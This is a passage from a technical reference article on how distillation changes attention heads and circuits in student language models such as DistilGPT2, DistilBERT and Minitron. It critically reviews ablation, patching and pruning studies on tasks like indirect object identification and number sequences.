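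Faumi and Sumanathilaka also used activation patching to test two earlier heads that encode the starting year, L0H1 and L1H5. In the teacher, these heads restored 61% and 56% of the lost score. The student heads with the same labels restored amounts equal to 52% and 47% of the teacher's lost score. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't trace the path from these heads through L4H1 to the output, so they have matched only parts of the circuit.

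A student can keep a head and still lose some forms of the ability it supports. Haskins and Adams tested the teacher and student on number sequences written in digits and in words. With digits, the logit difference fell from 6.11 in the teacher to 3.75 in the student. With words ("four, five, six"), it fell from 3.81 to −1.64, so the student on average gave the wrong word a higher logit than the correct one, even though it still had its next-number head.

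### Why does the student fail at IOI?

The student does worse than chance on indirect object identification. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that accuracy fell from 94.8% in GPT-2 small to 35.2% in DistilGPT2, where picking one of the two names at random would give 50%. The logit difference fell from 2.94 to −0.47, so the student tends to choose "John", the repeated name. They suggest it may favour names that have appeared more often, but they didn't test this. Haskins and Adams found a similar fall in logit difference, from 3.26 to −0.29.

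Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the failure to depth. They say that the IOI heads in layers 6 to 11 "have no direct counterpart in the student", because the student has only layers 0 to 5. This treats student layer 5 as the counterpart of teacher layer 5, although they also say that the student started from every other teacher layer. The inferred list gives a different picture:

| Class of IOI head | Heads in GPT-2 small | In teacher layers 0–5 | In the teacher layers probably copied |
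|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Name mover | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 8 | 13 |

The table uses the classes from Wang and colleagues, who identified three name movers and eight backups. Gong and colleagues used the same heads in their 2026 re-test, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka count five name movers and five backups. Two of their name movers, L10H6 and L11H2, are backups on the original list. One of their backups, L9H1, is the comparison head from the greater-than task and isn't on the original list.

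If the inferred list is right, DistilGPT2 started with copies of half the IOI circuit, including two of the three name movers. The evidence that these copies no longer work is weaker than it looks, because the tests probably examined the wrong heads.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched seven student heads with the same labels as early IOI heads in the teacher, and recovered almost none of the lost performance. According to the inferred list, only two of the seven, L0H1 and L0H10, come from the teacher heads with the same labels. Student L4H11, for example, would come from teacher L9H11 rather than from teacher L4H11, a previous token head. The copy of that previous token head should be student L2H11, where Haskins and Adams found an almost identical attention pattern, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't patch it.

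The search for name movers has a similar problem. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for the best match to each teacher head among the 20 student components that contributed most directly to the answer. For both L9H6 and L9H9, the best match was L0H1, whose attention pattern correlated slightly negatively with theirs. None of the matched heads attended more to "Mary" than to "John", as a name mover does. But the copies of L9H6 and L9H9 should be at L4H6 and L4H9, and the results don't include how those two heads behave on IOI sentences. L4H9 at least is still useful, since it is one of the six counting heads that Teplica found.

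Haskins and Adams reported a name mover in the student, L5H2, that loosely matches the teacher's L9H9. Its attention pattern has a similar structure but puts much less weight on "Mary". On the inferred list, L5H2 comes from L11H2, a backup that prefers the first "John" even in the teacher. That would explain the resemblance and the weak attention to "Mary". Both studies found that the student fails at the task, and neither found a head that reliably picks out the right name, so they disagree mainly about how close a match has to be.

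Halving the layers may have caused the failure by breaking the chain from the induction heads through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. On the inferred list, none of the four original induction heads has a copy in the student. The student seems to have one induction head, L3H10, but it is in the same layer as the copies of two S-inhibition heads, so those copies can't receive its output. This wouldn't make the task impossible, because the duplicate token heads could still supply part of the signal.

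DistilBERT also has six layers, half as many as BERT, yet it still solves IOI on average. Haskins and Adams report a logit difference of 5.27 for BERT and 3.69 for DistilBERT on 100 sentences, and their results on 500 sentences imply about 3.2 and 1.3. A model can therefore lose half its layers and still do a version of the task, which is further evidence against the idea that six layers are simply too few. But BERT reads text in both directions and may solve the task differently, so these results don't show what DistilGPT2 could have learned.

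### Can student and teacher heads replace each other?

Similar attention patterns don't prove that two heads do the same job. A more direct test is to move activations from one model to the other, which works here because the two models use vectors of the same length. rishabhranawat did this for the pronoun task. Replacing the student's activations with the teacher's made the student more confident but less accurate, raising the average logit difference by 68% and lowering accuracy by 7.7%. Replacing the teacher's activations with the student's did no significant harm.

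Removing a head from GPT-2 small often does little harm because other heads compensate, so the second result alone doesn't prove that the student's heads are good substitutes. Proving that would also require ablating the same teacher heads and finding a larger loss, and the post doesn't report that comparison.

### What disappears and what merges?

Haskins and Adams found one kind of head in both teachers but in neither student. They call it the similar-member head, after earlier work that described it as detecting repeated items. It is L1H5 in GPT-2 small and L1H11 in BERT. Their probes suggest that L1H5 mainly encodes the previous number in a sequence. They propose that students drop this function because it isn't crucial.

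Both heads are in layer 1, which is not on the inferred list of copied layers. If Hugging Face didn't copy that layer, the students never received these heads, so their absence is little evidence of how useful they were. Distillation would have failed to rebuild them rather than removed them.

The greater-than results complicate this explanation because the student's L1H5 clearly helps with that task. According to the inferred list, this head comes from the teacher's L2H5 and shares only its label with the teacher's L1H5. It may have taken on a similar role during training. The list could also be wrong about student layer 1, since the matched heads provide no evidence of where that layer came from.

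Skipped layers could also explain why one of the teacher's MLPs is missing from the student. The teacher's MLP 8 pushes the answer towards the last number given, and removing it raises the logit difference by 0.146. Haskins and Adams compared the main directions in which its output varies with those of student MLPs 3 and 4, and found cosine similarities of only 0.24 and 0.36. They interpret this as distillation filtering out a harmful behaviour. But layer 8 isn't on the inferred list either, so the MLP may have been missing before distillation started.

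The clearest candidate for a merger is the student's MLP 4. It resembles both MLP 9 and MLP 10 in the teacher, with similarities of 0.634 and 0.687, and all three help compute the next number. Copying explains the resemblance to MLP 9, since MLP 4 would have started as a copy of it, but layer 10 was among the layers skipped. The student may have learned to do the work of both MLPs in one layer, as Haskins and Adams conclude, or MLPs 9 and 10 may already have been so similar in the teacher that a copy of one would resemble the other. Measuring the similarity between the teacher's two MLPs, and between the teacher's MLP 10 and the student's MLP 4 before and after distillation, would show how much of the resemblance came from training.

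## Does the student depend more on each head it keeps?

When Haskins and Adams removed matched heads from GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, the student lost about twice as large a share of its performance as the teacher. The average component also mattered more in the students of the BERT and Llama pairs. These results are the main evidence that students concentrate a task in fewer heads. The size of the effect depends on the measure, because an equal drop is a larger percentage of a lower starting performance, and each student has the task spread over only half as many components.

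### The number-sequence experiment

Each prompt mixes a rising number sequence with irrelevant words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and stops just before the next number. The logit difference compares the correct number with the last number given. To predict the correct number, a model has to pick out the numbers, carry them to the end of the prompt and work out which comes next.

Haskins and Adams used mean ablation, averaging over corrupted prompts. To find each model's circuit, they went through the layers backwards and then forwards, deleting components and keeping those whose removal reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. The teacher's circuit alone retained 81% of the logit difference, and the student's retained 80%. Deleting only the circuit left the teacher with a logit difference of −0.28, down from 6.12, and the student with −0.31, down from 3.75.

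Haskins and Adams say that every component in the circuit passes the 20% test individually, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. When they tried different thresholds, the circuit had 28 to 30 components, including 10 or 11 MLPs, so it must be the teacher's. If removing each one reduced performance by at least 20%, the losses would add up to at least 560%. But they report an average loss of 3.06% across the teacher's 156 heads and MLPs, which adds up to only 477%. (These sums, and the conversions and ratios below, are this reference's own arithmetic.) Components whose removal helps the model could explain the discrepancy, but a simpler explanation is that the 20% limits the combined loss from all deletions. When Haskins and Adams raised the threshold from 10% to 30%, the share of the logit difference that the circuit retained fell from 91.9% to 70.7%, so the total loss stayed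 close to the threshold.

A head can therefore belong to the circuit without mattering much individually. To compare how much teacher and student depend on single heads, we need the single ablations:

| Role | Teacher head | Student head | Relative drop in teacher | Relative drop in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numerals | L4H4 | L2H4 | 33.18% | 87.73% |
| Moves numerals to the last token | L7H11 | L3H11 | 41.64% | 72.83% |
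| Produces the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | 34.94% | 77.57% |
| Detects similar members | L1H5 | none found | 27.83% | n/a |

Haskins and Adams also note that the student's next-number head puts more attention on the last numeral than the teacher's does (0.71 versus 0.55). They count this as further evidence of reliance. But attention only shows where a head reads from, and a head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the model's output.

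### Averages over all components

Three heads chosen for their importance might not represent the rest of the model. Haskins and Adams therefore ablated every head and MLP in all six models, one at a time, on 384 number sequences. The table shows the mean relative drop per component, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Pair | Teacher | Student | Student ÷ teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 | 3.06% [1.71, 4.66] | 12.24% [6.45, 18.83] | 4.0 |
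| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% [3.42, 9.57] | 16.89% [10.75, 23.55] | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron | 0.84% [0.59, 1.16] | 2.20% [1.58, 2.93] | 2.6 |

The Llama pair is the most informative, because both models are good at the task and the student is slightly better (a logit difference of 4.87, compared with 4.18 for the teacher). A weak student can't explain the result here. Eight of Minitron's components cost at least 20% when removed, but only two of Llama's do. Those two are the MLPs in layers 0 and 1, and removing either one wipes out the whole logit difference in both models. The student's other six are all in its last three layers:

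| Minitron component | Relative drop |
|---|---|
| MLP 13 | 35.30% |
| MLP 14 | 47.06% |
| MLP 15 | 80.61% |
| L13H27 | 64.48% |
| L14H1 | 45.64% |
| L15H22 | 74.35% |

Minitron probably kept the teacher's first 15 layers and its last one. If so, L13H27 and L14H1 began as copies of the teacher's heads with the same labels. Removing either head from the teacher caused a loss of less than 20%. In Minitron, the copies are near the end of the model, with few layers after them.

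Haskins and Adams then repeated the test on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions such as who received a particular award in 2010. The logit difference was 3.24 in the teacher and 2.53 in the student. Removing a component lowered the logit difference by more than 10% for 0.66% of the teacher's components and 1.89% of the student's. On number sequences, the shares were 0.95% and 2.27%.

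These percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because Llama has 1,056 heads and MLPs and Minitron has 528. The SimpleQA shares come to 7 components in the teacher and 10 in the student, and the number-sequence shares come to 10 and 12. By this count, the student relies on about as many components as the teacher, but on number sequences several of the student's matter much more.

### The same damage in logits

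A relative drop depends both on how much a head's removal costs and on how much the model had to lose. DistilGPT2 starts with a logit difference of 3.75 and its teacher with 6.12, so losing one logit costs the student 27% and the teacher 16%. Multiplying each relative drop by the model's baseline gives the loss in logits:

| Role | Loss in teacher | Loss in student | Ratio in logits | Ratio in percentages |
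|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numerals | 2.03 | 3.29 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Moves numerals | 2.55 | 2.73 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Produces the next number | 2.14 | 2.91 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The student still loses more in every row, but for the numeral mover the gap almost disappears. The paper gives no confidence intervals for individual heads and used only 100 examples for this part, so a gap of 0.18 logits may be noise.

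The same conversion, using the student's baseline of 3.92 on the 384 examples, reduces the ratio for the average GPT-2 component from 4.0 to 2.6. It raises the ratio for the Llama pair from 2.6 to 3.1 because the Llama student has a higher baseline than its teacher.

In the BERT pair, both baselines are close to zero. On the 100 examples that Haskins and Adams used for individual components, the logit difference was 1.17 for BERT and 0.49 for DistilBERT:

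| BERT component | DistilBERT component | Relative drops | Losses in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H2 (detects numerals) | L1H9 | 6.57% and 100.00% | 0.08 and 0.49 |
| L4H0 (moves numerals) | L0H0 | 10.83% and 44.34% | 0.13 and 0.22 |
| MLP 6 | MLP 2 | 84.35% and 100.00% | 0.98 and 0.49 |
| MLP 11 | MLP 5 | 76.68% and 4.98% | 0.89 and 0.02 |

The last row goes against the general trend, since the teacher depends heavily on its MLP and the student hardly at all. The outputs of those two MLPs are very similar (0.928 on a scale where 1 means identical), so components can have similar outputs and still differ in how much the model depends on them. Haskins and Adams conclude that the two models solve the task differently. The third row also goes against the trend when measured in logits. DistilBERT seems to depend more on these two heads than BERT does, and less on these two MLPs. The pairing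 of the heads is also doubtful, as explained earlier.

(Two different DistilBERT components have a drop of exactly 100.00%, and so do two MLPs in each of the Llama models. The figures may therefore be capped at 100%, in which case they understate the largest losses.)

The BERT averages are even less reliable. On the 384 examples behind them, DistilBERT's logit difference was −0.17 with all its components intact, so it gave the wrong number a higher logit. DistilBERT's average drop of 16.89% is 0.03 logits, and BERT's 6.26% is 0.04. Removing a component therefore has a slightly smaller average effect in DistilBERT than in BERT when measured in logits, even though the percentage is almost three times as high.

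DistilGPT2 has the same problem on indirect object identification, where its baseline is −0.29. Haskins and Adams report that removing many of its components causes large percentage drops, while removing most of the teacher's components has little effect. These percentages provide almost no evidence about redundancy, because a change of 0.29 counts as a 100% drop in the student but only 9% in the teacher, whose baseline is 3.26. The student also can't do the task, so it has no working mechanism that could be concentrated in fewer heads.

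### Why percentages can still be the better measure

Logits have no scale common to all models. If one model's logits were all half as large as another's, each head would add half as much and each ablation would change the logits by half as much, even if the two models worked the same way. Percentages cancel out this difference in scale. The difference matters less between a student and its teacher than between unrelated models, because distillation pushes the student's probabilities, and therefore the scale of its logits, towards the teacher's.

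Percentages are also closer to what a user would notice. Without its numeral detector, the teacher still has a logit difference of 4.09, or odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the right number. The student's logit difference falls to 0.46, or odds of 1.6 to 1, so it will get many sequences wrong.

Suppose a teacher has three heads that each add 2 to the logit difference, and its student has only two of them. Removing one head lowers the logit difference by 2 in both models, which is 33% of the teacher's total and 50% of the student's. The student's percentage is higher because it depends on fewer heads, even though neither head does more than it did in the teacher. For DistilGPT2, the percentage drops support the claim that the task depends on fewer heads, and the logit drops suggest that at least the numeral detector and the next-number head also do somewhat more than their counterparts in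 the teacher.

### Half as many components

Cutting the layers in half raises the average drop even if nothing else changes. If twelve heads share a task equally and each costs 5% when removed, six heads that share the same task will each cost 10%. GPT-2 small and BERT have 156 heads and MLPs each, and their students have 78. The Llama pair also differs by a factor of two. We can correct for this by multiplying each mean by the number of components, which gives the sum of all the single drops:

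| Pair | Sum in teacher | Sum in student | Ratio of sums | Ratio of sums in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 477% | 955% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| BERT | 977% | 1,317% | 1.35 | 0.3 |
| Llama | 887% | 1,162% | 1.31 | 1.5 |

(The BERT ratio in logits rests on the baseline of −0.17.)

So about half of each original ratio comes from the student having fewer components. If we halve the student's figures to allow for this, its confidence interval for the Llama pair becomes 0.79 to 1.46, which overlaps with the teacher's 0.59 to 1.16. Haskins and Adams argue that the Llama result is clear because the original intervals don't overlap. The adjusted intervals also overlap in the other two pairs. There could still be a difference despite the overlap, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked.

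This correction is also imperfect, because the sums aren't shares of a fixed total. They are between 5 and 13 times the logit difference, since the separate drops overlap when heads work in sequence, and the same logits are counted more than once. A six-layer student might have a lower sum than its teacher because its sequence of heads is shorter, or a higher sum because it has fewer ways to bypass each head. A constant sum is therefore only a rough baseline for "no change".

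In the Llama pair, the student's sum is 276 percentage points higher than the teacher's. The six late components listed above contribute 347 points, and the student's other 522 components add up to 815, a little less than the teacher's total. A few components near the output therefore account for the whole increase, which would be spread evenly over the student if halving the number of components were the only cause. This is the best evidence of concentration in any of the three pairs, although half of those six components are MLPs rather than heads.

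Haskins and Adams have another way to compare the importance of components, but it can't measure concentration. They divide each component's drop by the largest drop in the same model, which gives an influence $I$ between 0 and 1. They then match each teacher component $c_T$ to the most similar student component $c_S$, with similarity $S$, and average over all $|M|$ matches:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)} S(c_T, c_S)\,\big(1 - |I_T(c_T) - I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

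The GPT-2 pair scores 0.945 out of 1, even though the student's average drop is four times the teacher's. If every drop in a model doubled, the influences and the score would stay the same. Most components also have almost no influence in either model, and these near-zero values count as agreement. The score falls when the models differ in which components matter most, but it doesn't separate those differences from differences in what the components write.

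### Do students lack backup heads?

Haskins and Adams argue that the student has larger drops because it lacks backup heads, and that it lacks them because it has fewer parameters. They inferred this lack from single ablations rather than testing for backups directly, and single ablations can support only part of the conclusion.

Removing L2H4 cuts the student's logit difference by 88%, so the rest of the student clearly can't make up for it. But this result doesn't explain why the teacher's logit difference fell by only 33%. The teacher may have had a duplicate head, a backup that took over, or another route to the answer that doesn't involve numeral detection. It may also have had a component that works against the right answer, and that did so less once the head was removed. Each of these would make the teacher's drop smaller, and a student that lost any of them would look more fragile.

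The three main heads also seem to work in sequence. If the model had no alternatives to these heads, removing any one of them would cause a loss close to 100%. The student comes near that, losing 73% to 88%, while the teacher loses 33% to 42% and so must have some way around each head. These alternatives may already have been active in the intact teacher, or they may have become active only after the ablation.

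Haskins and Adams name only one candidate, the teacher's L4H10, which they call "likely a backup" for the numeral detector L4H4. But the patching result would be the same if the two heads were duplicates. They are also in the same layer, so neither can read the other's output, and L4H10's output doesn't change when L4H4 is removed. L4H10 could still become more important after the removal if later heads need only one of the two signals, but it seems more likely to be a duplicate than a backup.

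Removing the two heads separately and together would help to decide. The predictions, in terms of the interaction defined earlier, are:

| If L4H10 is | Removing L4H10 alone | Removing both |
|---|---|---|
| a duplicate whose effect adds to that of L4H4 | costs something | costs the sum of the two |
| one of two heads of which later layers need only one | costs little | costs much more than the sum |
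| irrelevant to this task | costs nothing | costs the same 33% as L4H4 alone |

For the student, the first pair to try would be L2H4 and L2H10, where a copy of L4H10 should be. A search for unknown backups would need conditional co-ablation, which compares each head's effect with and without the primary head. With one primary head, that means 287 ablated runs for GPT-2 small and 143 for DistilGPT2. These runs take little compute. Gong and colleagues scored all the heads in GPT-2 small in 5.7 seconds on a single GPU with 48 prompts, and those in Llama 3.1 8B in six minutes.

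The comparison would be fairer if it excluded the effect of LayerNorm rescaling the residual stream, which can compensate for a removed head without any backup heads. Gong and colleagues did this for the IOI circuit by fixing every LayerNorm's scale at its value in the intact model. The known backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the average growth for all other heads fell below zero.

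The other is to weaken the primary head by a quarter or a half instead of removing it, which would leave more room for a second ablation to lower the student's logit difference. Without L2H4 that difference is 0.46, and removing the student's whole circuit takes it to −0.31, so a second ablation can hardly lower it by more than about 0.8. A backup head might go unnoticed simply because the student is already close to failing. Weakening the teacher's primary head by the same fraction would keep the comparison even.

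If many heads became more important in the teacher but few or none did in the student, that would support Haskins and Adams's explanation. If heads gained similar importance in both, the student's larger drops would need another explanation. No one seems to have published a measurement of self-repair in a distilled student on any task.

### Can students lose layers as easily as their teachers?

Pruning is a second way to compare redundancy. If distillation uses up a model's spare capacity, pruning should hurt a student's performance more than its teacher's.

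Michel and colleagues could remove 40% of BERT's heads before its performance dropped noticeably, but a matching experiment on DistilBERT is hard to find. Running their procedure on both models, fine-tuned for the same task, would allow a direct comparison.

For whole layers, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, tested both BERT and DistilBERT. They deleted layers from the top, fine-tuned what was left for three epochs on each of seven GLUE tasks, and compared the scores with those of the full model after the same fine-tuning. Two of the tasks have only 277 and 408 test examples, and their scores jump around so much that Sajjad and colleagues left them out of their later analyses. The averages below, calculated from the scores for each task, are therefore given with and without those two:

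| Share of layers removed | BERT, five stable tasks | DistilBERT, five stable tasks | BERT, all seven | DistilBERT, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 0.51 points | 0.57 points | 1.33 points | 0.49 points |
| One third | 1.08 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| One half | 1.93 | 2.71 | 2.91 | 3.28 |

DistilBERT can lose a third of its layers about as easily as BERT can. This surprised Sajjad and colleagues, because DistilBERT is already a compressed version of BERT. Its performance drops clearly more than BERT's only when both lose half of their layers, which leaves DistilBERT with three.

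The comparison changes if we remove the same number of layers from each model instead of the same share. Removing two layers lowers BERT's score on the five stable tasks by 0.51 points and DistilBERT's by 1.06. So each of the student's layers matters about twice as much, as expected for a model with half as many. The number of components had a similar effect on the averages from Haskins and Adams.

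However, like the two head-pruning studies from 2019, the two experiments differ in whether the rest of the model could adapt after the removal. Haskins and Adams left the remaining weights alone, while Sajjad and colleagues let the remaining layers adapt, so a student might collapse when it loses a layer and still recover after three epochs of training. GLUE tasks may also need much less of the model than number sequences do, and removing only the top layers spares the lower ones, which Sajjad and colleagues found to be the most important. Their results count against the idea that distillation leaves no spare capacity, but they don't show whether a student can compensate for the sudden loss of one head.

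Heads can also become more important without distillation. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) describes a summarization model that could lose 34 of its 64 heads without much harm. After pruning, the remaining heads mattered more than heads had in the full model. Removing any one of six heads from the pruned model caused a statistically significant fall in ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one.

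Some models are distilled without losing any heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examines reasoning models made by training an existing model further on a stronger model's outputs. About two-thirds of the heads in the original model's circuits stayed active, as did all the MLPs, and the circuits gained many new heads. Distillation seems to have added heads to the circuits here rather than concentrating the work in fewer.

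The new heads contribute, but the reported effect is modest. Switching off a selection of them lowered the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, or about one problem. Results for the older heads depended on the model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter student, removing the heads involved in answering trivia questions could reduce scores to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter student, removing heads that the base model had used could improve overall performance.

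## Is distillation the cause, and do other training methods change the result?

Haskins and Adams attribute the student's larger drops to its smaller number of parameters. But in all three of their pairs, the student also has fewer layers, starts from copied weights, and learns from the teacher's outputs. Any of these four differences could make single heads matter more.

### Separating the four differences

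One could separate most of these effects by training four small models of the same shape, on the same text and for the same length of time:

| Model | Layers | Starting weights | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 12 | random | text |
| Small model without a teacher | 6 | random | text |
| Random-start student | 6 | random | teacher's outputs |
| Layer-pruned model | 6 | copied | text |
| Ordinary student | 6 | copied | teacher's outputs |

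With $R$ as a model's dependence on single components, such as the sum of its relative drops, the comparisons are:

$$\text{size} = R_{\text{small}} - R_{\text{teacher}}$$
$$\text{copying} = R_{\text{student}} - R_{\text{random start}}$$
$$\text{imitation} = R_{\text{student}} - R_{\text{pruned}}$$

In the GPT-2 pair, the drops sum to 477% in the teacher and 955% in the student. If the small model trained without a teacher also reached about 955%, size would be enough to explain the difference. If the layer-pruned model stayed near 477%, imitation would be the likelier cause. Comparing the random-start student with the small model also isolates the effect of imitation, but neither model starts with copied heads, so the result could differ from the estimate based on the layer-pruned model.

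Sanh and colleagues trained a version of DistilBERT from random initialization, and it scored lower on GLUE. Ablating the heads of such a model would show how much it relies on each one, which GLUE doesn't measure.

Separating the effect of fewer layers from the effect of fewer parameters requires models of different shapes. DistilGPT2 has half its teacher's layers but two-thirds of its parameters, because it keeps the full-size token embeddings. A narrower 12-layer model with 82 million parameters would show the effect of reducing parameters alone. Looped models allow another comparison because they run the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) sets up head ablations in looped and ordinary models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters. Each ablation in a looped model removes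 one use of a head rather than the head itself, so the percentages of heads removed aren't directly comparable.

Some similarities between DistilGPT2 and its teacher could come from copied weights rather than distillation. Thornton identified heads in DistilGPT2 whose attention depends mainly on relative position. Their numbers match those of the positional heads in the teacher's layers 0 and 4, apart from one borderline head. Thornton concludes that this classification passes through the distillation loss, but the student probably started with copies of those layers. When Thornton fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text without a teacher, six of its seven positional heads also remained positional throughout, so heads like these can persist without imitating a teacher.

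Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its steps fit within the student's layers. They tested one teacher-student pair and one training method, so their results can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of the other three differences either. They suggest trying other losses, such as ones that train the student to match the teacher's attention or internal states.

### What do the compression slopes show?

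Haskins and Adams estimate how quickly models become more fragile as developers remove parameters. If $D_T$ and $D_S$ are the average relative drops in the teacher and student, and $C$ is the share of parameters removed, the slope is

$$\beta = \frac{D_S - D_T}{C}$$

The table gives it per tenth of the parameters removed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Because the student has half as many components as the teacher, the last column subtracts twice the teacher's average drop from the student's, rather than subtracting it once.

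| Pair | Parameters removed | Extra drop in percentage points | Extra drop per tenth removed | Same, allowing for fewer components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.9% | 9.18 | 2.69 [0.92, 4.65] | 1.8 |
| BERT | 39.4% | 10.62 | 2.68 [0.94, 4.56] | 1.1 |
| Llama | 50% | 1.36 | 0.27 [0.14, 0.43] | 0.1 |

The near-identical slopes for GPT-2 and BERT look like a regularity, but the agreement disappears after this correction.

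A more basic problem is that each slope comes from a single pair. Suppose the extra drop has one part that grows with compression and another part, $\delta$, that comes from copying and imitation whatever the student's size:

$$D_S - D_T = \beta C + \delta$$

One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, $\beta$ and $\delta$. For GPT-2, the equation holds exactly with $\delta = 0$ and a slope $\beta$ of 2.69 points per tenth, or with $\beta = 0$ and $\delta = 9.18$. Haskins and Adams assume $\delta = 0$ in their calculation. The confidence intervals don't help choose between these fits, because they reflect uncertainty about the total extra drop, not about how it divides between the two terms.

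A second student of a different size, distilled in the same way from the same teacher, would give another equation. Assuming a straight line, if removing 20% of the parameters added 5 points to the drop and removing 40% added 8, the slope would be 1.5 points per tenth of the parameters removed and $\delta$ would be 2 points. Distilling a teacher into a student of its own size would also measure $\delta$ directly, because any extra drop couldn't come from lost parameters.

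Pooling the existing pairs doesn't solve the problem. Haskins and Adams describe a clear correlation between compression and fragility, but the pair with the most compression has the smallest extra drop. The correlation is clearer when we rank all six models by size:

| Model | Parameters | Distilled? | Average drop | Sum of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | yes | 16.89% | 1,317% |
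| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | yes | 12.24% | 955% |
| BERT | 109 million | no | 6.26% | 977% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | no | 3.06% | 477% |
| Minitron | 4 billion | yes | 2.20% | 1,162% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | no | 0.84% | 887% |

The average drop falls with every step up in size, which is what we would expect if size were the only cause. Much of this is because larger models tend to have more components. The sums don't follow size, and they don't follow distillation consistently either, since undistilled BERT has a slightly higher sum than DistilGPT2. (BERT's low baseline on this task makes its percentages unreliable.)

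### Does redundancy grow with size?

Comparing undistilled models of different sizes from the same family can show the effect of size without distillation, although the larger models usually have more layers and heads as well as more parameters.

Thornton compared three sizes of GPT-2 with DistilGPT2. Instead of deleting heads, he replaced their attention with fixed patterns, or rounded their queries, keys and values to 4 bits. "Content" heads are those whose attention doesn't follow a positional pattern, and "mixed" heads lie in between. The table gives the change in perplexity and, in brackets, the number of heads altered:

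| Change | DistilGPT2 | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content heads attend equally to all visible tokens | +44.4% (5) | +88.9% (7) | +1.5% (4) | +5.4% (11) |
| Positional and mixed heads follow a fixed positional pattern | +14.1% (13) | +15.6% (20) | −0.5% (27) | −2.1% (64) |
| All heads use 4-bit queries, keys and values | +6.6% (72) | +27.6% (144) | +3.2% (384) | +2.3% (720) |

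The two larger models degrade much less than GPT-2 small under all three changes. DistilGPT2 also degrades less than its teacher in every row, even though Thornton altered at least as large a share of its heads. Haskins and Adams found the opposite on number sequences. Thornton tested on only six passages, and an average over ordinary text can hide a collapse on one task, but Thornton's result counts against the idea that distilled students are more fragile in general.

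*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar advantage for larger models. Removing a model's five strongest induction heads destroyed 3.6% of the benefit from induction in GPT-2 large and 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, the two smallest losses, and up to 63.7% in other models. However, five heads are only 0.7% of the heads in GPT-2 large and 3.5% of those in GPT-2 small, so this comparison also favours larger models.

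In four of the models, the five heads mattered on their own. In those models, the loss from removing the five heads plus the loss from removing the rest of their group was much larger than the loss from removing the whole group at once. This negative interaction suggests that the heads work in sequence rather than as backups for one another.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In Pythia-14M, removing these heads clearly hurt performance more than removing comparison heads did, with the share of performance retained about 21 percentage points lower. In Pythia-410M, the effect was small and disappeared when measured at the model's best layer. This is consistent with greater overlap between heads in the larger model, but the paper doesn't test for that overlap by removing heads jointly.

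Other studies count spare heads instead of measuring the damage from losing one. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* finds 21 name-copying heads in GPT-2 small besides the three known name movers. Six of the 21 are known backups. In GPT-2 medium, it finds 31 besides those already known. The larger model has more of these additional heads, but they make up a smaller share of all its heads, about 8% compared with 15% in GPT-2 small. The counts come from the heads' weights alone, so they show what the heads could do rather than what they do when another head is missing.

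*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) searched for heads to remove from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to improve its image representations. The search removed 31% of the heads in the smallest vision model and 40% in the largest, which the paper presents as support for the idea that larger models have more redundant heads. But the search removed heads because they hurt the representation, which doesn't show that other heads could do the same job.

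Results from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) point the other way. The experiments removed half of the eligible heads in models of several sizes. They measured repair by comparing the model's output with what it would have been if the remaining components hadn't responded to the removal. When the removed heads included many of the most important retrieval heads, which find relevant information earlier in the text, repair was positive but smaller in larger models. When the heads were random, repair was close to zero on average and had no steady trend with size.

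Removing half the heads can also remove the ones that would have compensated for the loss. A large model may therefore work well without five heads but compensate poorly when half are removed. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes but reported no general trend with size.

Larger models seem, on balance, to tolerate the loss of a few heads better, so size is a serious alternative explanation to distillation. The Pythia models would allow a direct test, because their developers trained several sizes and published 154 checkpoints of each. One could distil Pythia-410M into a student with the same shape as Pythia-160M, then compare the student with the ordinary Pythia-160M. The checkpoints would also make it possible to compare the two when they perform equally well. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that Pythia models of different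 sizes tend to acquire the same abilities after about the same number of training tokens, so comparing them after equal training would also make sense.

### How does circuit distillation work?

Another way to look for the cause is to change the training method while keeping the student's size fixed. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained students to match both the teacher's answers and the activity of particular heads in the teacher. The teacher was a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students were existing Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion.

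There were two tasks. In entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it reads a short story and has to work out what a character believes, even if the character didn't see everything that happened. The method has four steps:

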